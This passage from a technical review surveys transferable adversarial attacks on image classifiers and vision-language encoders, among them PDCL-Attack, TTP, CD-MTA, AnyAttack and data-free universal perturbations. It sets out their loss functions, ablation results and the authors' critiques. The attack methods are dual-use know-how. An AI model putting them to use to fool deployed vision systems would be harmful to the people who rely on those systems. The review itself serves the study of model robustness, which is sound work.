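PDCL-Attack corrects the mismatch between feature spaces. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, run the perturbed image through CLIP's image encoder and compare the result, p′, with CLIP's own text vectors. Let t be the vector for the image's true class and w the vector for a wrong class, the least similar of 16 drawn at random. The generator minimises

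cos(f(x), f(x′)) + ‖p′ − w‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖p′ − t‖)²

The first term is the cosine loss on the surrogate's features. The second pulls the perturbed image towards the wrong class, and the third pushes it away from the true class. In this loss, moving the image towards the words for a bicycle does make it more bicycle-like to CLIP. Gradients also flow back through CLIP's image encoder, so CLIP is a second surrogate.

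The third term probably has little effect. The distance between two unit vectors is below 1 only when their cosine similarity is above 0.5, but CLIP typically gives an image and its own caption a similarity of around 0.3. Suppose a perturbed image has a similarity of 0.3 to its true class and 0.2 to the wrong class. Its distance from the true class is √1.4, or 1.18, so the third term is zero. The second term is 1.6 and supplies all of CLIP's gradient. If the code matches the formula, almost all of the text's effect is to pull the image towards a wrong class.

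Yang and colleagues get the text vectors from a learned prompt. They replace the words "a photo of a" before each class name with 16 trainable vectors. They train these vectors to improve CLIP's classification of ImageNet photographs, using 16 labelled images per class. CLIP stays frozen, and so does the prompt once generator training begins.

Their ablation adds these parts step by step, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. The ImageNet column covers eight networks, including two vision transformers.

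| CLIP terms added to the cosine feature loss | Birds, cars and aircraft | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.07 | 42.93 |
| GAMA's terms | 48.56 | 40.91 |
| PDCL-Attack's terms, "a photo of a [class]" | 46.69 | 40.35 |
| PDCL-Attack's terms, learned prompt | 43.91 | 38.60 |

Replacing GAMA's terms improves the fine-grained result by 1.9 points, and learning the prompt improves it by another 2.8. Three runs of the complete method gave results between 43.38% and 44.24%, so the prompt's contribution is unlikely to be due to chance. Learning the prompt changes only the directions of the text vectors, not the form of the loss or the encoders.

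The wording mattered less among hand-written prompts. Five of them, including "a sketch of a [class]", gave accuracies from 46.14% to 47.81%. The weakest of the five contained a word vector that Yang and colleagues redrew at random in every training step, but it still did better than GAMA's terms.

They attribute the learned prompt's success to text features that remain effective when the kind of image changes, but their measurements of CLIP offer limited support for this. The prompt raised CLIP's accuracy from 66.7% to 71.9% on ImageNet photographs, but only from 46.1% to 46.3% on sketches and from 74.0% to 74.6% on paintings, cartoons and other renditions. A better fit to ImageNet's classes would explain these figures at least as well.

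#### The second encoder

PDCL-Attack changes the loss and adds a powerful network at the same time. It lacks a control that pushes the perturbed image away from the clean one in CLIP's image space without using text. If that control performed as well as PDCL-Attack, the text would be unnecessary.

Indirect evidence suggests that PDCL-Attack is more than an ordinary two-surrogate attack. CLIP's image encoder here is a ViT-B/16, so an attack that relied on it as a surrogate should transfer especially well to an ImageNet classifier with that architecture. PDCL-Attack reduced that classifier's accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 67.05% under the cosine loss to 65.53%. On Inception-v3, a convolutional network, it reduced accuracy from 41.20% to 32.99%. FACL-Attack, which has no second encoder, left ViT-B/16 with a slightly lower accuracy of 65.21%. Additional surrogates also don't always help. When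 Aich and colleagues trained GAMA against three classifiers together, the attack on Pascal VOC networks was weaker than with VGG-19 alone.

PDCL-Attack and FACL-Attack also have nearly the same results on the nine fine-grained classifiers, at 43.91% and 44.05%, with the same surrogate, source data, targets and budget. PDCL-Attack uses an encoder trained on 400 million captioned images, while FACL-Attack uses noise, a frequency filter and a second VGG-16 layer. Training takes about 33 hours for PDCL-Attack, 14 for FACL-Attack and 12 for the plain cosine loss. These results suggest that several kinds of regularisation can bring a similar improvement to a generator that would otherwise overfit to its surrogate, although checking this would require an experiment that combined the two methods.

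Nakka and Alahi point out that GAMA, PDCL-Attack and FACL-Attack all retain a loss that separates clean and perturbed features at a middle layer. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the fine-grained classifiers had 79.30% accuracy under GAP and 51.07% under the cosine feature loss. Text guidance and frequency bands account for a further drop of about 7 points.

Neither form of CLIP guidance lowered accuracy much on hardened networks. On the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, accuracy fell from 78.64% on clean images to 75.10% with PDCL-Attack, 75.11% with the cosine loss, and 75.52% with GAMA.

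### Removing the labels

A feature loss needs no labels, but PDCL-Attack's loss uses the true class of every training image, and its prompt also needs labelled examples. Yang and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. If the push away from the true class is nearly always zero, the per-image labels may be unnecessary in practice. GAMA needs less label information because its text term uses only the list of classes and a record of which ones occur together.

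Later work has also moved away from text. Wu and colleagues, for example, built an attack on DINO and MAE. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) removes labels from targeted attacks by pretraining a generator on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, without using class labels or captions. Each training image serves as the target instead of a class. The generator receives CLIP's vector for that image and produces a perturbation meant to make CLIP's vector for an unrelated picture match it. A contrastive loss pulls each perturbed picture towards its target image and pushes it away from the others in the batch.

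This means the number of possible targets doesn't depend on a list of classes, and a generator can train on far more varied images than ImageNet contains. Zhang, Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator on smaller datasets, in some versions with additional encoders as surrogates, and tested it on models that process images and text together.

Their results separate the effect of the fine-tuning loss from that of the encoders more clearly than the PDCL-Attack ablation does. The table shows the average retrieval score for the attacker's intended match when the target is ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP. Higher scores mean a stronger attack.

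| Fine-tuning loss | CLIP as the only surrogate | With additional encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 16.04 | 27.22 |
| Contrastive, in both directions | 17.34 | 33.66 |

Switching from the cosine loss to the contrastive loss adds 1.3 points with one encoder and 6.4 points with several. Adding encoders while keeping the cosine loss adds 11.2 points. An older attack on image classifiers, adapted to the task, reached 15.22, so web-scale pretraining with a single encoder gave only a small lead.

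On a second task, which was to judge whether a statement fits an image, the single-encoder version succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the adapted attack. With additional encoders, its success rate rose to 44.8%. Training on unlabelled web images is therefore feasible, but most of the transfer in these tests came from using more than one encoder.

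## Targeted attacks: matching a class distribution or a single example image

An untargeted attack on a 1,000-class network succeeds if the network predicts any of the 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack requires one specific class. Suppose a perturbation to an image of a bird changes a second network's logits for bird, aeroplane and boat from 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 3 and 2.8. The network now predicts "aeroplane", which is enough for an untargeted attack. An attack targeting "boat" has failed, even though the boat logit rose the most.

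Measured transfer rates are also much lower for targeted attacks. The plain iterative attack that Wang, Ge and colleagues ran on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of photographs. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) aimed a similar attack at chosen classes. ResNet-50, the surrogate, assigned the chosen class to 93.74% of the perturbed photographs, while VGG-19 did so for 0.92%.

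They think this happens because such attacks follow the surrogate's class boundaries, which differ between networks. Two networks may place the boundary of "bird" in roughly the same place but have different classes on the other side. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds that a targeted perturbation must both hide the original class and trigger the new one. It argues that losses on class scores leave too much of the original class in the image, while losses on intermediate features transfer well but aren't specific enough to trigger one label.

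### Matching the outputs of a whole class

Naseer, who also led the work on relativistic cross-entropy, proposed with his colleagues a generator called Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP). Each target class needs its own generator and about 1,300 photographs of that class. At every training step, the surrogate processes a batch of perturbed images and a batch of target-class photographs. Softmax turns its outputs into probabilities, p for a perturbed image and q for the photograph paired with it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

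KL(p‖q) = Σ_j p_j log( p_j / q_j )

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q usually changes its value. The loss adds both directions:

L = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

Suppose a surrogate has only two classes, bird and boat, and q is (0.1, 0.9) for a photograph of a boat. A weakly perturbed bird gives p = (0.8, 0.2). Then KL(p‖q) is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or 1.36, and KL(q‖p) is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.15. The loss is their sum, 2.51. The table compares this loss with cross-entropy towards "boat" as the perturbation gets stronger.

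| Perturbed image (bird, boat) | Two-way KL loss | Cross-entropy towards "boat" |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 2.51 | 1.61 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.11 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the surrogate becomes more confident in the target class. The KL loss is lowest when the surrogate gives the perturbed image the same probabilities as the real photograph, and it rises again if the perturbation makes the surrogate more confident than that.

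The two losses are closely related, though. If q were (0, 1), KL(q‖p) would be the cross-entropy towards "boat". TTP adds information from real photographs about how a class relates to the others, such as how much probability the surrogate assigns to other kinds of truck when it is shown a fire truck. With a surrogate trained on ImageNet's labels, p and q are probabilities over the 1,000 classes, so the loss still works on class scores, even though Naseer and colleagues present it as independent of class boundaries.

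"Distribution matching" is also a slightly loose name, because these terms pull the outputs for all perturbed images towards one central output for the class and don't reproduce how much real photographs of it vary. Images are paired at random, so over many steps each perturbed image is compared with many photographs of the class. On average, KL(q‖p) is smallest when p is the mean of the photographs' outputs, and KL(p‖q) is smallest when p is their normalised geometric mean, neither of which depends on the source image.

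TTP's loss has two more terms. For one, TTP randomly rotates, crops, flips or recolours a copy of each source image. The generator also perturbs this copy, within the same budget, and the KL loss compares the result with the target-class photographs. This favours patterns that survive such changes.

The other term, neighbourhood similarity matching, compares how similar images are to one another. It computes cosine similarities between the surrogate's outputs for the target-class photographs in a batch, and does the same between the perturbed images and the perturbed copies. Softmax converts each row of similarities into probabilities, and the two-way KL divergence compares the two sets. Suppose two boat photographs have a similarity of 0.8. A photograph's similarity to itself is 1, so the first photograph's row is (1, 0.8), which becomes (0.55, 0.45) after softmax. If a perturbed bird has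 a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy and 0.3 to the copy of a perturbed dog, its row becomes (0.65, 0.35). The generator can make the rows match by raising the 0.3 to 0.7. The term thus pushes unrelated source images to become about as similar to each other as two photographs of the target class.

### The ten-class test

Naseer and colleagues trained generators for ten ImageNet classes, including goose, hippopotamus, fire truck and parachute, and ran each on the 49,950 validation photographs that don't show its class. The perturbation budget was 16. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the target model assigned to the chosen class. The older generators are GAP and the relativistic method, whose targeted loss adds only a constant to cross-entropy.

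| Surrogate → target | Best per-image attack | Best older generator | TTP, ImageNet sources | TTP, painting sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 4.61 | 16.26 | 45.77 | 45.53 |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-152 | 1.78 | 5.89 | 27.18 | 26.72 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 11.21 | 54.28 | 68.72 | 71.35 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 12.01 | 64.58 | 78.15 | 73.09 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 19.43 | 73.57 | 81.64 | 84.76 |

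Replacing ImageNet sources with paintings changed these results by at most about five points, and sometimes improved them. Switching the surrogate from VGG-19 to ResNet-50 had a much larger effect, raising success on DenseNet-121 by 36 points. This is probably because, with this loss, the generator learns about the target class only from the surrogate and the 1,300 photographs, and the source images just supply the content to be overridden.

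At most, the domain shift here affects only the images. The surrogate and every target classifier were trained on ImageNet, and the loss compares each perturbed image with photographs from ImageNet's training set.

The ten target classes weren't unusually easy. Another test, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, used 100 target classes, one drawn at random from each of 100 groups of ten. Success was 77.48% on DenseNet-121 and 69.55% on VGG-19, about four and nine points lower than with ten classes.

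Part of TTP's lead comes from the altered copies, which the older generators did not use. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, adding the copies raised average success from 63.5% to 78.8%. A third of that gain came from one class, hippopotamus, which rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while grey owl stayed at about 57%. The best evidence for the KL loss is an ablation on a VGG-16 trained on stylised images, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture. In that test, the basic KL loss alone more than doubled the success of either older loss. However, it also used the 1,300 photographs, whereas the older losses used only a class number.

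Training against more surrogate models also raised the success rate on DenseNet-121. The rate rose from 81.64% to 94.39% with four ResNets instead of one, and from 45.77% to 71.41% with four VGG networks.

Wang, Yang and colleagues keep the two-way KL loss and add a feature term to capture information that class scores miss. A small classifier estimates the probability that an image's intermediate features come from the target class, and the generator learns to raise that probability. They also erase random squares of the perturbation during training so that the generator can't concentrate it in one part of the image. They report a success rate of 95.13% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, but a fair comparison with TTP's 45.77% would require the same target classes and perturbation budget.

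### A surrogate without labels, and hardened targets

TTP also works when the surrogate has no class scores. Naseer and colleagues used MoCo, a network that learns image features without labels, as the surrogate and applied softmax to its features. Their generators beat GAP and the relativistic method, even though both used surrogates trained with labels. This supports their argument about class boundaries much better than the main test does, because MoCo has no boundaries between ImageNet's classes.

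Their claim that this removes the cost of labelled data is only partly right. It removes the need for a labelled surrogate, but somebody still has to collect 1,300 photographs of fire trucks and leave out everything else, which amounts to labelling one class.

Adversarial training stopped most of these attacks. The targets here were ResNet-50s, the same architecture as the surrogate, which makes transfer easier.

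| ResNet-50 target | Clean accuracy | TTP, budget 16 | TTP, budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on stylised images only | 60.18 | 30.17 | 41.52 |
| Trained on stylised and ordinary images | 74.59 | 87.40 | 91.27 |
| Adversarially trained, budget 0.5 | 73.73 | 4.63 | 46.82 |
| Adversarially trained, budget 1 | 72.05 | 0.56 | 16.35 |

The training budgets are presumably on the same 0–255 scale. If so, training against changes of a single grey level was enough to block changes of 16, though it lowered clean accuracy by four points. Four ResNet surrogates together reached only 1.24% on the hardest of these targets at a budget of 16, but they reached 34.21% at a budget of 32.

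Much of what TTP adds to an image is probably the target class's texture. The network trained only on stylised images can't rely on texture, and it was fairly resistant to the attack. Adding ordinary photographs to its training removed that resistance.

### When the surrogate has no such class

Under full domain shift, the surrogate may have no output for the class the attacker wants. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, used a related surrogate class instead. To find one, they ran ordinary images from the surrogate's classes through the target model and recorded its predictions. If the target model classified most lizard images as snakes, a perturbation that makes an image more like a lizard might make the model predict "snake".

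They optimised each image separately, with a budget of 16 and two or three surrogates together, and compared two kinds of loss. One was cross-entropy towards the stand-in class. The other was a feature loss, which raises the probability, according to small classifiers attached to several layers, that the features belong to the stand-in class, while also moving them away from the clean image's features. Most of their tests split ImageNet into groups of classes, such as "snake" or "large vehicle", and gave the surrogates and targets different groups. In others, the surrogates knew ImageNet and the targets knew Places365, a dataset of scenes. These are some of the average success rates in percent:

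| Wanted class | Stand-in class | Cross-entropy | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2 | 65.3 |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Spider | Insect | 7.0 | 44.4 |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Campsite (Places365) | Mountain tent | 2.0 | 59.5 |
| Hot spring (Places365) | Geyser | 0.1 | 6.6 |

The choice of loss matters a great deal when the target network has different classes from the surrogate. The surrogate's class boundaries are then irrelevant to the target, whereas the feature loss manipulates properties, such as scales or jointed legs, that both networks may have learned.

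But a strong relation between two classes did not guarantee a successful attack. The target networks often classified clean boats as large vehicles, yet perturbing images toward boat features almost never produced that prediction. Inkawhich and colleagues also chose the most promising pairs, so the success rates don't describe an arbitrary class. Finding those pairs required querying the target networks, which strict full domain shift rules out. For Places365, they ran all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set through one of the target networks. An attacker could perhaps guess the pairs instead, because most of the relations were intuitive and barely changed with the target's architecture.

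### One example image instead of a class

TTP requires a stand-in, and each TTP generator handles only one class. Fang, Kong and colleagues note that training a generator for every class takes a lot of computation when an attacker wants to target many. Their generator, CGNC, handles multiple classes by taking CLIP's vector for the class name as a second input. In *Any Target Can be Offense*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues present GAKer, which is designed to also target classes not seen in training. Its second input is an image of the target class.

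Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, also removed class information from the loss. Their Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA) perturbs a source image so that its features resemble those of a single example image from the target class.

One encoder processes both images and turns each into a 56×56 grid of features. A feature injection module then merges the two grids in a series of blocks. Each block normalises the source features z and rescales them with numbers computed from the target features:

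z ← γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the source features at each position. Small convolutional layers compute γ and β from the target's grid, with separate values for every position and channel. If the example shows a bird's head at the upper left, the module can produce head-like features at the upper left of the source. A common style-transfer alternative uses one scale and one shift per channel for the whole image, which would lose the head's location. A decoder turns the merged grid into a perturbation, which the method smooths and clips as TTP does.

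The main loss compares the surrogate's intermediate features for the perturbed image x′ and the example t:

L_feat = 1 − cos( f(x′), f(t) )

This loss reverses the cosine loss of *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, pulling the adversarial image's features towards another image's instead of pushing them away from the clean image's. The cosine compares features position by position, so two photographs of the same bird in different parts of the frame can score as very different. CD-MTA's generator can match the example's layout because it receives the example as input, whereas a TTP generator doesn't receive the photographs its output is compared with and so couldn't match theirs.

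A second loss, the feature reconstruction objective, has the same form but uses the generator's own encoder E in place of the surrogate:

L_fr = 1 − cos( E(x′), E(t) )

The generator minimises 10 · L_feat + L_fr, and neither loss contains a label. Gradients from L_fr update only the injection module and the decoder, because the encoder has to learn from clean images.

Gonçalves and colleagues report that without L_feat, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time on ImageNet. That ablation is hard to interpret because L_fr alone never updates the encoder, which would have kept its random starting weights. Removing L_fr is more informative. Success fell only slightly in most tests, but with a DenseNet-121 surrogate, it fell from 15.59% to 6.08% on one car classifier. As with untargeted feature losses, a middle layer of the surrogate worked best, ahead of deeper features and class scores.

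### Tests on unseen classes

CD-MTA's generator trained on images from 200 ImageNet classes, and Gonçalves and colleagues then used examples from the other 800 as targets. They retrained CGNC with the same 200 classes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the success rates in percent were:

| Target | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 2.45 | 41.69 | 63.31 |
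| DenseNet-121 | 2.09 | 23.80 | 34.64 |
| VGG-19 | 1.84 | 26.02 | 33.40 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.42 | 5.85 | 7.04 |
| ViT | 0.34 | 1.44 | 8.87 |

A generator that ignored the example would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so CD-MTA clearly uses it. This flexibility greatly lowers the success rate, though. TTP, which trains a dedicated generator for each of its 100 classes, reached 77.48% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, more than twice CD-MTA's rate. CD-MTA took about 72 hours to train for all its targets, compared with about 205 for GAKer and 277 for CGNC. It succeeded at most 0.56% of the time against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist small changes to every pixel.

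The "unseen" classes are unseen only by the generator. The surrogate was trained on all 1,000 classes, so its features can represent the unseen ones too. Gonçalves and colleagues make this objection to GAKer, which passes the example through the surrogate at attack time. CD-MTA doesn't do that, but its generator still learned to imitate features from a surrogate trained on all 1,000 classes. Training the surrogate on only the generator's 200 classes would make the test stricter.

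The full-domain-shift tests avoid the problem. They used classifiers for seven other datasets, with source images and examples from those datasets' evaluation sets. The source and the example always showed different classes. If the classifier's prediction doesn't depend on the example, a wrong prediction will match the example's class about once in K − 1 times, where K is the number of classes. An attack that can't control the predicted class can therefore score at most about 1/(K − 1), and only if it fools the classifier on every image. The results below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and those for birds, aircraft and cars are averaged over three classifiers.

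| Target dataset | Highest rate without control | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 9.37 |
| Aircraft | 1.0 | 1.76 | 0.87 | 14.98 |
| Cars | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 12.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 4.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.1 | 9.86 | 3.60 | 11.76 |
| STL-10 | 11.1 | 10.24 | 3.90 | 6.69 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 11.1 | 9.87 | 2.00 | 19.26 |

CD-MTA has real control over the predictions of the bird, aircraft and car classifiers, where it succeeds at least 12 times as often as chance, though about seven in eight attempts fail. The CIFAR-10 and STL-10 results are inconclusive. On CIFAR-10, CD-MTA's success rate barely exceeds the most an attack without control could achieve, and on STL-10 it falls below that level. These rates would indicate some control if CD-MTA fooled only a minority of the images, but Gonçalves and colleagues don't report how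 many it fooled. CGNC's success rates are close to the maximum possible without control on most datasets, so it may cause many errors with almost no influence over which ones.

The 17.26-point lead that the paper highlights for cross-domain attacks is CD-MTA's lead over GAKer on SVHN. CD-MTA leads CGNC by 9.39 points on the same dataset, and much of CGNC's score there could be due to chance. The bird, aircraft and car results are stronger evidence for CD-MTA. Training against three surrogates together added about five points on those three datasets.

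### Overfitting and data leakage

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that earlier multi-target generators overfit to their training classes. To test this, they made 40,000 adversarial examples using only the 800 unseen classes, kept those that the target classifiers misclassified, and counted how many were assigned to one of the 200 training classes. The share was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer, compared with about 20% for random noise, as expected for 200 of 1,000 classes, and a similar share for CD-MTA.

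The comparison may unfairly favor CD-MTA, because a successful attack lands in the requested class, which is one of the 800 unseen classes. If the count includes successes, a stronger attack automatically has a lower share of images in the training classes. For example, if an attack fools every image, reaches the requested class 35% of the time and lands in a training class 20% of the time, then 20/65, or 31%, of its failures land in training classes, which is no better than CGNC's share. Counting only failures would settle this. The success rates are better evidence of overfitting, at least for CGNC, which reached unseen classes only 2.45% of the time on the surrogate it trained against. The evidence is much weaker for GAKer, which reached them 41.69% of the time on the same network.

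Attacks described as cross-domain, including TTP, CGNC and the method of Wang, Yang and colleagues, have been accused of data leakage. Their generators may train on paintings, but the surrogate was trained on the target classifier's dataset, and the loss uses images or labels from that dataset. This is true of TTP, so its results with paintings don't measure transfer under full domain shift. But "leakage" is a harsh word, since Naseer and colleagues openly report using 1,300 ImageNet photographs per class and mostly claim transfer to unknown architectures.

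CD-MTA needs only a single image of the target class at attack time and none in training. Gonçalves and colleagues justify this requirement by pointing to face recognition, where an attacker who wants to impersonate someone will have a picture of that person. Four years earlier, Inkawhich and colleagues had made targeted attacks work between networks with no classes in common, so Gonçalves and colleagues go too far in writing that cross-domain attacks had previously been possible only without a target. The earlier method did, however, optimise every image separately and need the attacked network's outputs on clean images to choose stand-in classes.

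## Training with little or no source data, and why perturbations cross domains

CD-MTA takes class labels out of the loss but still trains on ImageNet photographs. Other researchers have removed the images too, leaving the attacker with only a trained classifier. Most of this work produces a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The goal is a pattern δ, with no entry larger than the budget ε, such that

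f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for most images x

where f gives the predicted label. A generator that ignored its input would produce exactly this, and some trained generators come close. Nakka and Alahi, for example, found much the same circular texture on every image. Universal perturbations are therefore a simpler setting in which to ask why attacks transfer.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal adversarial perturbations in 2017 with an algorithm called UAP. It goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change a photograph's label, the algorithm finds roughly the smallest extra change that would move the perturbed photograph across the nearest class boundary, adds it to the pattern and trims the result to stay within the size limit. It stops once the pattern fools a chosen share of the photographs.

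### Maximising activations

With no images, there are no labels to flip. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, instead feed the pattern itself to the surrogate and make every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible. They minimise

−log( m₁(δ) · m₂(δ) · … · m_K(δ) )

where mᵢ(δ) is the mean activation at layer i and K is the number of layers. They reason that false activations at one layer mislead the next, until the last layers can no longer pick out the image.

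If two layers have mean activations of 2 and 8, raising the first by 1 increases their product from 16 to 24, while raising the second by 1 increases it only to 18. The loss therefore puts the most weight on raising activations in the layers where they are lowest. A sum would increase by 1 in either case, and Mopuri and Garg found that using a sum gave weaker perturbations.

The optimisation took one to two minutes per network, compared with one to four hours for UAP. Mopuri and Garg did use 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of the pattern to keep.

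*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) presents the successor method, GD-UAP. Its loss uses the Euclidean norm of each layer's activations (the square root of the sum of their squares) instead of their mean. Activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) have the same mean but norms of 2 and 4, so the new loss favours strong responses in a few places. When both versions used real photographs, the change raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 72.68% to 77.77%.

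Noise images helped more. *Fast Feature Fool* shows the surrogate a pattern with values between −10 and 10, but in an attack the pattern lies on top of an image with values up to 255. GD-UAP can add the pattern to Gaussian noise, d, with the mean and range of real photographs, and minimise

−Σ_d log( ‖l₁(d + δ)‖ · … · ‖l_K(d + δ)‖ )

where lᵢ is the full set of activations at layer i. On VGG-16, this raised the fooling rate from 45.47% to 63.08%. Without the noise, GD-UAP did slightly worse on that network than *Fast Feature Fool*, which reached 47.10%.

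Activation losses are closely related to the feature-distance loss. If a blank image produced no activations, the norm of the pattern's activations would equal the distance between the pattern's features and the blank image's. GD-UAP without noise is therefore roughly a feature-distance attack at every layer, with a blank image as its only source image.

The loss needs no class scores, so Mopuri and colleagues could also use it on networks that don't classify images. On one network that estimates depth from a photograph, the share of pixels with an accurate estimate fell from 82.9% to 46.0%.

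### Recovering stand-in images from the classifier

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, make their own training images. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels to raise the surrogate's logit for a class c:

class impression of c = argmax_x a_c(x)

where a_c is the logit. They stop when the surrogate's probability for the class reaches a level drawn at random between 55% and 99%, to get a mix of easy and hard examples. Ten impressions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes make a training set of 10,000. The impressions wouldn't pass for photographs, but they contain natural-looking fragments of the class in many positions and orientations.

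A generator then learns to turn ten random numbers into a universal pattern, v. Its fooling loss is

−log( 1 − p_c(x + v) )

where p_c is the surrogate's probability for the class it predicted before the attack. Differentiating this with respect to the class's logit gives a push of strength p_c, which is strong while the image resists and fades once the attack succeeds. Plain cross-entropy does the reverse. A second term rewards differences between the surrogate's outputs for the same impression under different patterns, so that the generator doesn't settle on only one.

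All of these papers used a budget of 10 and ImageNet's validation photographs. The table gives their reported fooling rates, in percent, averaged over the same six ImageNet networks.

| Method | Training images | Surrogate itself | Other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast Feature Fool* | None | 56.6 | 36.0 |
| GD-UAP | Gaussian noise | 69.2 | 45.1 |
| *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* | 10,000 class impressions | 77.0 | 56.1 |
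| UAP | 10,000 ImageNet photographs | 84.3 | 52.3 |

The generator trained on class impressions fooled the surrogate less often than the one trained on real photographs, but its perturbations transferred slightly better. The two generators also used different losses, so the class-impression generator might have done even better with real photographs. The method is "data-free" only in a limited sense, because the class impressions come from a surrogate trained on ImageNet, and every target in the table was trained on the same photographs.

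### Later data-free attacks

In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) keep the activation loss but get their training images from the perturbation itself. They noticed that a classifier labelled one whole perturbation "safe" but labelled regions cropped from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method, PSP-UAP, adds the current perturbation to noise, enlarges random crops of the result and treats them as images to attack. It also rotates, rescales or shuffles the crops. It is meant to give more weight to crops whose predictions the perturbation has changed least.

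(The printed loss can't do this, because it puts the weight w inside the logarithm. Since log(w·A) = log w + log A, a fixed weight drops out of the gradient. The code presumably applies it differently, because Lee and colleagues report that weighting generally helps.)

They compared PSP-UAP with SGA-UAP, a recent universal attack that trains on ImageNet photographs. These are the average fooling rates on the other four networks in their test:

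| Surrogate | PSP-UAP, no photographs | SGA-UAP, ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 66.5 | 53.2 |
| VGG-16 | 70.5 | 62.0 |
| VGG-19 | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 70.1 | 71.8 |

SGA-UAP fooled the surrogate more often in every case, at 92% to 98% compared with 81% to 96% for PSP-UAP. PSP-UAP may transfer better partly because it rotates and rescales its images, since the comparison includes no version of SGA-UAP that does the same. Lee and colleagues also chose their settings using ImageNet's training set, which doesn't fit well with the claim to use no data.

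Reported baselines vary widely in this literature. Lee and colleagues list GD-UAP's fooling rate on VGG-16 as 90.01%, while the original paper gives 63.08%. Like most work on data-free attacks, Lee and colleagues' work covers only ImageNet classifiers, so it provides little evidence about full domain shift.

### Three explanations of transfer

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit "non-robust features" in the training data. These are patterns that help predict the class but are brittle and mean nothing to people. Two classifiers trained on similar data would learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that disrupts those features in one classifier would also disrupt them in the other.

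Another explanation is geometric. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) studied how far the adversarial regions of different classifiers overlap. If two networks place their class boundaries in similar positions, a perturbation that crosses one boundary will often cross the other. Naseer and colleagues extended this idea in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, suggesting that different image domains might occupy overlapping low-dimensional manifolds, which are thin regions within the space of all possible pixel arrangements. They gave no measurement of that overlap. They also appealed to non-robust features in the same reply, so the two explanations could both be true.

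Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that, in a universal attack, the perturbation carries the dominant features and the image acts as noise. This reverses the usual view of a perturbation as noise added to an image.

They fed VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and computed the correlation between the 1,000 logits for the sum and those for each part. After they added moderate Gaussian noise to a photograph, its logits still had a correlation of 0.91 with the clean ones. After they added a universal pattern aimed at "sea lion", the correlation with the clean logits was close to zero, and the logits followed those of the pattern instead. An untargeted pattern dominated less, and when a perturbation was made for one particular image, the image's own features remained the stronger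 influence.

None of these authors sets out what their explanation implies for training a generator. The predictions below are inferences.

| Explanation | Losses that should transfer best | Source images |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Those that damage features many classifiers use | Should matter if they fail to activate those features |
| Overlapping boundaries or manifolds | Those that push images over the surrogate's boundaries | Should resemble the target's images |
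| Dominant perturbation | Those that build one pattern strong enough to override any background | Should matter little, under many losses |

### Does the choice of images matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction that source images matter little by training targeted universal perturbations on ImageNet and three stand-in datasets: MS-COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday scenes, and Places365. For each image, their loss raises the target class's logit until it exceeds every other class's logit by a set margin. With GoogLeNet as both the surrogate and the target model, the average success rate over eight target classes was between 58.9% and 60.0% for all four datasets.

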